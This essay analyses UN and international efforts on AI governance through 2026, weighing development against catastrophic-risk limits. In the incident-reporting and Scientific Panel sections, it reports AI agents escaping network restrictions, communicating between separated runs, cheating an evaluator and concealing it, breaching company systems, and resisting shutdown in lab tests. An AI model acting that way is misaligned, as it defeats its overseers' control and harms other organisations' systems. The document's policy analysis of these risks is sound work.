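The Security Council, which can bind states, has discussed AI several times without making a binding decision. The United Kingdom convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States convened the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). Digital Watch's *9821st meeting* records that Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, chaired the second meeting, which covered opportunities as well as dangers.

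South Korea held a larger Security Council debate on 24 September 2025. Guterres named four priorities: human control over the use of force, regulation, reliable information in conflicts, and closing the gap in AI capacity. Bengio asked for more research on safe AI and for technology to verify agreements between countries that do not trust each other. The other expert, Yejin Choi of Stanford University, argued for smaller models that more countries could build, shared public infrastructure and fellowships, which was closer to the Group of 77's position. Council members disagreed about whether governance should be central or national, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*.

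The UN Security Council's meeting of 23 September 2026 was its first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems, including loss of control. France called the meeting while holding the Council's monthly presidency. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued that AI is a matter of international security because it gives more people access to cyber, biological and chemical expertise that they could use for harm. Foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot added in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026) that models acting outside their designers' limits are a real threat, and that it would be naive to assume governments hear of every incident.

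The first part of this argument fits the Security Council's existing work, since the Council has long dealt with weapons of mass destruction. Loss of control fits less obviously, because it could cause harm that no state or armed group intended. But the Council has stretched its remit before, in 2014, when it declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security.

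Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic all asked for international cooperation, but they wanted different things from it:

- Bengio called for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design, as Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports. He also wanted governments to license frontier AI, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*.
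- Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast reporting of incidents, and secure channels for sharing news of vulnerabilities. He said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways for states to evaluate frontier systems and verify what others are doing.

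Russia's deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, objected to both the forum and the approach. He said that states set the specific forms of human control at national level, and that international dialogue should proceed by consensus among governments. *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026), from the Russian legal news agency RAPSI, also reports his complaint that Western states are overrepresented on the Council and that the Global South would struggle to be heard there. His point about representation is fair, though Russia's own veto is part of the imbalance. His view of national control works less well for frontier AI. His examples included limits on target types and on where a system operates, which suit weapons that a state owns but do little for a country threatened by a model that a company develops abroad.

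China asked for equal weight on development and security, and the United States warned against any drift towards global governance.

### What governments had agreed by December 2026

Two days before that Council meeting, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched an appeal for human control of frontier AI. The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), had 22 signatories at launch, from 20 countries and the European Commission. They made three numbered requests, the second of which combines safety and capacity:

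1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses thresholds of capability.

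The leaders of Kenya and South Africa signed, as did ministers from Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, so some G77 members want limits as well as investment. None of the Security Council's five permanent members had signed at launch.

France and the United Kingdom joined the next initiative, a declaration that nine governments and nine companies signed in Paris on 9 November. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) committed its signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, covering biological and cyber misuse as well as loss of control. Developers promised to disclose known risks and to build ways of shutting their models down, including during training. The signatories also committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems, but left open whether these needed a new cooperation mechanism. OpenAI and Anthropic signed,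 but Google and the US and Chinese governments did not, nor did any Chinese company. By 23 November President Emmanuel Macron of France was claiming that 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders supported the declaration.

At the Barbados summit that day, Guterres called for talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and independent oversight. He wanted states to develop it within a year, Xinhua reported, but his term ends in December 2026. The Finnish minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded the Finnish-Norwegian appeal, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*.

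None of this meets the red lines campaign's demand. The Paris signatories listed no prohibited uses or behaviours, and the Barbados framework was a proposal for talks. Some narrower red lines exist. The United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons, the EU bans certain uses of AI within its territory, and UNESCO's members have rejected social scoring in a non-binding text. As of early December 2026, governments had no global agreement on red lines that included a means of enforcement.

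### What an international institution might do

Researchers had been designing institutions for this purpose since 2023. That year Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart, Robert Trager and colleagues including Bengio proposed four bodies in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*: one to build scientific consensus, one to set standards and possibly monitor compliance, one to spread access to advanced AI, and one to bring leading researchers together to work on safety. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager and other colleagues suggested an organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. Members would refuse imports made using AI from uncertified countries.

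Some later proposals are more restrictive. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China cap the size of training runs and track AI chips to verify compliance.

The table compares these ideas by function. Its last column gives the likely demands on a state that hosts no frontier developer.

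| Function | 2023 | 2025 and 2026 | Likely demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | Expert commission (Ho and colleagues) | The UN's Scientific Panel | Nominate experts and supply local evidence |
| Standards and certification | Certified countries (Trager and colleagues) | Common standards (Finland and Norway); licensing (Bengio) | Pass laws and run a competent regulator |
| Verification | Monitoring by a standards body (Ho and colleagues) | Technical body (red lines campaign); chip tracking (Scher and colleagues) | Declare large computing sites and admit inspectors |
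| Emergency response | Less developed in these two proposals | Alerts (Paris); meetings when AI crosses thresholds (Finland and Norway) | Staff an incident team and report promptly |
| Joint research | Shared safety project (Ho and colleagues) | More global research on safe AI (Bengio) | Little, beyond optional money and researchers |

Certification could be the hardest of these for poor countries, which might lose trade because they could not afford a regulator. The G77 warned against standards of this kind in May 2026. Emergency response also needs staff that many countries lack. Verification would cost most of these countries little at first, since they have few advanced chips to declare.

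Under a cap on training, states with no frontier developer would give up the chance to build one, while the United States and China kept the systems they already had. The access body that Ho and colleagues proposed could offer those states access to frontier models in return, much as the nuclear bargain offers access to peaceful nuclear technology. But it would need the cooperation of the companies that own the models.

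### Vague lines, vetoes and company interests

Some of the suggested red lines are arguably too vague to enforce. Diplomats would struggle to agree on when persuasion becomes "superhuman". The line on self-improvement has a larger gap, because it covers only systems that act without human authorisation. A company that authorises its AI to help build a better one would not cross it, although Bengio told the Council in 2025 that this practice could speed up AI progress. The organisers answer that negotiations should produce the precise definitions. That is reasonable for a campaign, but it means the hundreds of signatories have supported having limits without endorsing any particular one.

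Verification is harder to answer. The organisers point to the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors have overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. AI models are harder to track than chemicals, which inspectors can weigh, because developers can copy models in secret. The organisers also cite the Biological Weapons Convention, but it is a weak precedent because it has no inspectorate and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining. Large training runs are easier to check than finished models because they need many specialised chips in one or a few places. Bengio himself says that verification still needs technical advances in software and hardware, so a treaty negotiated now might have to begin with limits inspectors can already check.

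The veto is a more basic obstacle, because the United States and China host most frontier developers and either can block a binding Security Council decision. The organisers note that coalitions of smaller states, without the largest military powers, produced the Mine Ban Treaty and the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons. But no nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear treaty, and an AI treaty without the main developers' home countries would leave most of the danger unaddressed.

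Two replies are better. The first is that permanent members sometimes agree to rules that mostly bind others. In 2004 the Council required every state to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state groups. Amodei's proposed ban on AI-aided biological weapons could follow that model, though it would do little about loss of control inside a US or Chinese company. The second is to set conditions on market access. Macron argued in his message to the Barbados summit that companies should have to accept the Paris principles before selling in a country. A large market could impose that condition without the Council, but Barbados would have much less leverage alone.

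The last objection, which AI ethics scholars also make, is that the companies giving the warnings stand to gain from them. The rules these companies ask for could also help them, since licensing and testing can keep out smaller competitors. Bengio acknowledged to the Council that many people suspect a marketing stunt, but replied that the agents' behaviour is well documented and that independent experts have validated it. He also criticised the companies, saying that the race between them "is not a law of nature" and that they could slow down if they chose.

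The companies' requests are easier to judge by how much they would burden the companies themselves. Altman's principle that nobody should build a system without strong evidence of safety could be a heavy burden on OpenAI if outsiders judged the evidence. In Paris, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", which leaves them a good deal of room to decide for themselves.

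## Whether the UN has to choose, and whether it can deliver either

The officials who run the UN's work on AI mostly deny that it has to choose between building capacity and reducing catastrophic risk. Guterres's priorities have covered safety, human rights, capacity and transparency together, and he kept asking for capacity after he began calling runaway AI an existential threat. On 1 July 2026 he said AI could be "the most powerful engine for development", warned of the harm it can cause and told governments, "Do not wait" (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). He also promised proposals to help countries build capacity. In his farewell speech that September, he asked states whether they would tackle inequality "before societies fracture" and govern AI "before it governs us" (Lederer, *What will the next leader of the UN need*,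 2026).

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN Secretary-General's technology envoy, connects the two aims more concretely. He said in Barbados that many countries cannot test foreign models or respond to cyberattacks, describing a lack of capacity as a safety problem.

Neither man gives up much by supporting both development and work on catastrophic risk, because neither can make rules for states or companies, and both need the goodwill of the G77 as well as of rich donors. The choice arises when someone has to divide a budget, fill a two-day agenda or decide whether a company may release a model.

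Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, and in early December the Security Council had still not agreed on a successor, so nobody can yet assess the next Secretary-General's views on AI. A candidate needs nine votes and no veto. According to Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026), Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, who heads the UN's trade and development agency, led the tenth straw poll on 30 November with 11 favourable votes, but two permanent members opposed her. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates had eight, with one permanent member against.

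Rafael Grossi, who runs the International Atomic Energy Agency, trailed with seven. Agency heads carry out the mandates that states give them, so their current jobs are weak evidence that Grynspan would favour development or Grossi inspections when it comes to AI. ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reports that some diplomats think a senior official may have to act as caretaker. A caretaker would be badly placed to push for the framework on AI risk that Guterres wants within a year.

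### Where the aims fit together and where they collide

Shared incident reporting is the easiest case for those who say the UN need not choose between development and catastrophic risk. A September 2026 brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, describes what happened between May and July when OpenAI was training and testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks. The agents got past network restrictions, communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. No human directed the individual steps. The Panel noted that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern, which is the main argument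 for pooling reports.

A pooled report only helps a country that can act on it, though. Someone there has to identify the exposed local systems, check them for signs of intrusion, and patch or disconnect them. A government with no incident response team could receive the same warning as Germany and do very little with it.

Trained staff also improve the incoming reports. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) gave the example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and local languages. Trained staff in the region would probably notice such a scam before a developer in California did.

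Money for testers and response teams serves both aims, while money for crop forecasting does so only indirectly, if at all. There is also a limit to how much can be shared, because attackers can learn what to try from a detailed report of an unrepaired flaw. Companies will therefore resist sending full details to 193 governments. A UN system would probably need different levels of access, and poorer states would want to know who decides which level they get.

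That suspicion is stronger when the proposal is to license frontier models or to slow their development so that safety work and rules can keep up, which is called pacing. Pakistan has warned that pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping". A cap that left the strongest systems with those who already had them would be gatekeeping.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, sharpen the conflict. The Scientific Panel found that they let a country keep sensitive data at home, and that the producer cannot revoke access. But users can also remove the safeguards, and the producer can neither detect this nor intervene. A health ministry in Islamabad could therefore keep using a model if the foreign company that made it changed its mind, but the company could not recall the model if it proved dangerous. A licence that required developers to be able to withdraw models above a certain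 threshold would in effect ban the open release of those models.

Developers already restrict access to some AI models without any UN rule. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model was finding software flaws that human reviewers had missed for decades, including a 27-year-old one in the OpenBSD operating system. Developers gave such models only to selected organisations and launch partners. This was defensible because the same ability helps attackers, but it also meant that most of the world's defenders could not use the models.

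Safety advocates reply that they want to restrict a few frontier systems, which most countries have no prospect of building and little need for. The Panel's findings on the benefits of task-specific AI support their case. One such system has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, and it worked because a care network already existed to treat the patients it flagged. Advocates can add that poorer countries would gain from limits because, as the Panel also found, they are disproportionately vulnerable to misuse.

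This is a good reply for the uses of AI that most ministries want now. It gets weaker with time because open models keep improving, so a threshold that exempts all of them this year could cover the best of them in a year or two. The Panel raised the problem of open-weight models reaching capabilities that could threaten national infrastructure. States that accepted such a threshold would want something in return. The Panel mentioned preferential access to companies' models and credits for computing time as ways to support local developers, but a provider can withdraw both.

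### What the Scientific Panel found, and how firmly

The Panel's 40 members wrote the preliminary report in about a month and a half, using data up to May 2026. They found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will not violate their instructions, and no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The members wrote that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but they gave no probability.

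AI computing power and model development are concentrated in the United States and China. The United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters and China has 15 per cent, leaving 10 per cent for everyone else. In 2025, US institutions produced 59 notable models, Chinese institutions produced 35, and the rest of the world produced 13.

Maria Ressa told reporters at the launch that the findings were "the minimum we all agree on", according to a United Nations transcript. The written disclaimer is more cautious, describing a broad consensus in which no member has to endorse every point. It leaves open whether any of the 40 members would agree with a government that disputes a particular finding.

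The members also said that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make a biological weapon, but that the extent of the risk is poorly understood. They could not say with confidence whether productivity gains on single tasks will add up to growth across an economy, and most of their evidence came from rich, English-speaking countries. They found little evidence about which governance measures work. The case for safety first therefore rests on a well-supported finding about missing safeguards and a very uncertain estimate of the damage. The case for development first also rests on mixed evidence, with solid figures on concentration but widely differing forecasts of what AI will add to economies, and little evidence from poorer countries.

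Supporters of either priority could fairly quote the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) press release. In it, Yoshua Bengio stressed that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, and a few paragraphs later Gill said that "AI will not close divides by itself".

The Panel found, less conveniently for either side, that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. This shortage extends beyond the South, so a programme to train model evaluators might attract participants from Europe too. The Panel also wrote that the Global Fund for AI "may help", which is about as close to a recommendation as its mandate allows. Bengio defended that limit at the launch, saying that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work and damage its ability to supply evidence.

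The Panel's brief on AI agents, released on 21 September, two days before the Security Council met on frontier AI, went into more detail on loss of control. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio named three conditions for loss of control: an AI system has a goal that conflicts with what people intend, it is able to pursue that goal, and nothing around it prevents it from doing so. He said all three had now come together in a real system. The members did not predict severe loss of control or give a date for it, but they suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, which is the Security Council's responsibility.

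Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the Panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery. They would rather discuss the company's legal liability, and they ask why the Panel chose this incident for its first brief. Their criticism is a little unfair, because the Panel's own "default interpretation" of the incident was neglect of basic cybersecurity. But the disagreement matters for what the UN should do. If the cause was carelessness, national courts and regulators have most of the tools they need. If current training methods tend to produce agents with goals of their own, as the Panel fears, then every developer has the problem and no single country's liability law will contain it. One incident can't settle which explanation is right, though the Panel pointed to wider research that found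 similar behaviour.

### What came out of Geneva

The first Global Dialogue drew more than 3,000 participants in July 2026, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The co-chairs, the ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, finished their 18-page summary on 8 September. In it they identified four areas of emerging agreement, which UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

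- AI holds promise for sustainable development, provided that states weigh opportunities against risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Divides in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills persist, so investment, cooperation and access to technology are essential.
- Governments and companies must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, at every stage of an AI system's life.
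- Governing AI is too large a task for any one government, company or institution, and the UN's universal membership makes it well placed to bring them together.

The second of the four points of agreement is entirely about capacity, as is part of the first. None of the four mentions loss of control, catastrophic risk or frontier models. Delegates may still have discussed these, since safe and trustworthy AI was one of the Dialogue's four themes. A list of agreements leaves out whatever states argued about, and they disagree most about severe risk. Still, a diplomat who reads only the four points would conclude that the UN's job is to support development and protect children.

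Critics complained less about this balance than about how little agreement of any kind such a forum can produce. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that the inclusiveness that gives the Dialogue its legitimacy also makes substantive agreement harder. At a human rights side event in Geneva, participants told the Global Network Initiative, a group that works on free expression and privacy, that AI governance at this level had created platforms for exchange but still included the people affected only symbolically, without giving them real agency.

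The next Dialogue meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and its co-chairs will have to decide how much of those two days to spend on severe risk.

### What the UN can do without the United States

The United States once led the UN's work on AI. In March 2024, under President Joe Biden, it sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on the subject. The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus, promoting "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development and asking states to help developing countries gain access.

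The Trump administration let resolution 79/325 pass without a vote in August 2025, but a month later Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the Scientific Panel by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, even though two of the panel's 40 experts are American. The United States maintained its position in September 2026, when it warned the Council about a drift towards global governance at a meeting where two US chief executives asked for international cooperation.

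This opposition is a greater obstacle to binding limits on frontier AI than to capacity-building. Any binding limit needs US consent, because the US has a veto in the Security Council and most frontier AI companies are American. Capacity-building can go ahead without it, since the General Assembly can set up a voluntary fund by majority vote and other countries can pay into it.

But a new AI programme needs funding, and the UN is short of money. Lederer reports that this is mainly because the United States owes it billions of dollars, and that the shortage has forced major cuts to humanitarian and development programmes. States are also trying to eliminate hundreds of the UN's existing tasks. In June 2026 they changed, on a trial basis, a rule that required the UN to return "unspent" money it had never received. The change helps the UN keep operating but raises no money for AI. Even with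 donations, a Secretariat that is closing programmes will find it hard to run a new one well.

Argentina, like the United States, has resisted rules, arguing that governments should not regulate before they have seen the harm. This position is defensible, because early rules can aim at the wrong danger, and large companies can usually bear compliance costs more easily than new ones, including new ones in developing countries.

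The Panel described the other half of the problem as an "evidence dilemma", in which it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. This is a good answer to Argentina's argument where the harm would be permanent. But the argument still holds for most everyday uses of AI, where a government can watch what happens and correct its rules.

### Leaving the danger to Washington and Beijing

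One way around the deadlock would be for the United States and China to deal with severe risk between themselves, perhaps alongside coalitions of willing states, while the UN keeps capacity-building. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, Axios reported. Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, and China, in its account, called for keeping AI "always under human control".

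This route is attractive because companies in the two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, so their governments could impose a limit without persuading anyone else. They could also discuss dangerous capabilities in private, which they would not do in front of 191 other delegations.

The talks have produced little so far. Trump gave no details of the guardrails. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included this. An incident channel between two governments also would not alert a third country whose systems an American or Chinese AI agent had broken into, unless one of the two governments chose to pass on the warning.

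Coalitions are more open, although the host still decides whom to invite. The Finnish-Norwegian appeal and the Paris declaration both attracted governments outside the usual group. Over the summer, France brought India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt into summit discussions on AI, some of which were about sharing information on incidents, as Tanner and colleagues describe.

Most states would have no say under either arrangement, and defenders of the UN think this is reason enough to keep severe risk on its agenda. That somewhat overstates the value of having a say. If the United States and China agreed on a limit that prevented a disaster, Zambia would be safer even if it had not been consulted. And the say that states currently have at the UN is limited to a place at a two-day meeting that ends in a summary.

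Exclusion would do the most harm when the details of a limit are set. The two governments would decide how capable a model can be and still be released openly, and who gets access to systems above that line. Those decisions are about development as much as safety, so the proposed division of labour would leave much of the G77's subject, development, to the two countries with the most to protect.

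The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests a way to combine the two routes. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to a disarmament committee in Geneva. Countries without nuclear weapons pressed for stronger provisions on disarmament and access to peaceful nuclear technology, and got them before the General Assembly endorsed the treaty in 1968. Many of those countries complain that the nuclear powers never met their disarmament obligations, so the bargain gave them less than it promised. For AI, the equivalent demands might be prompt notice of serious incidents and access to models that providers could not cut off at will. But as of early December 2026 the United States and China had not published a joint draft on AI that other countries could seek to amend, as they did in 1967.
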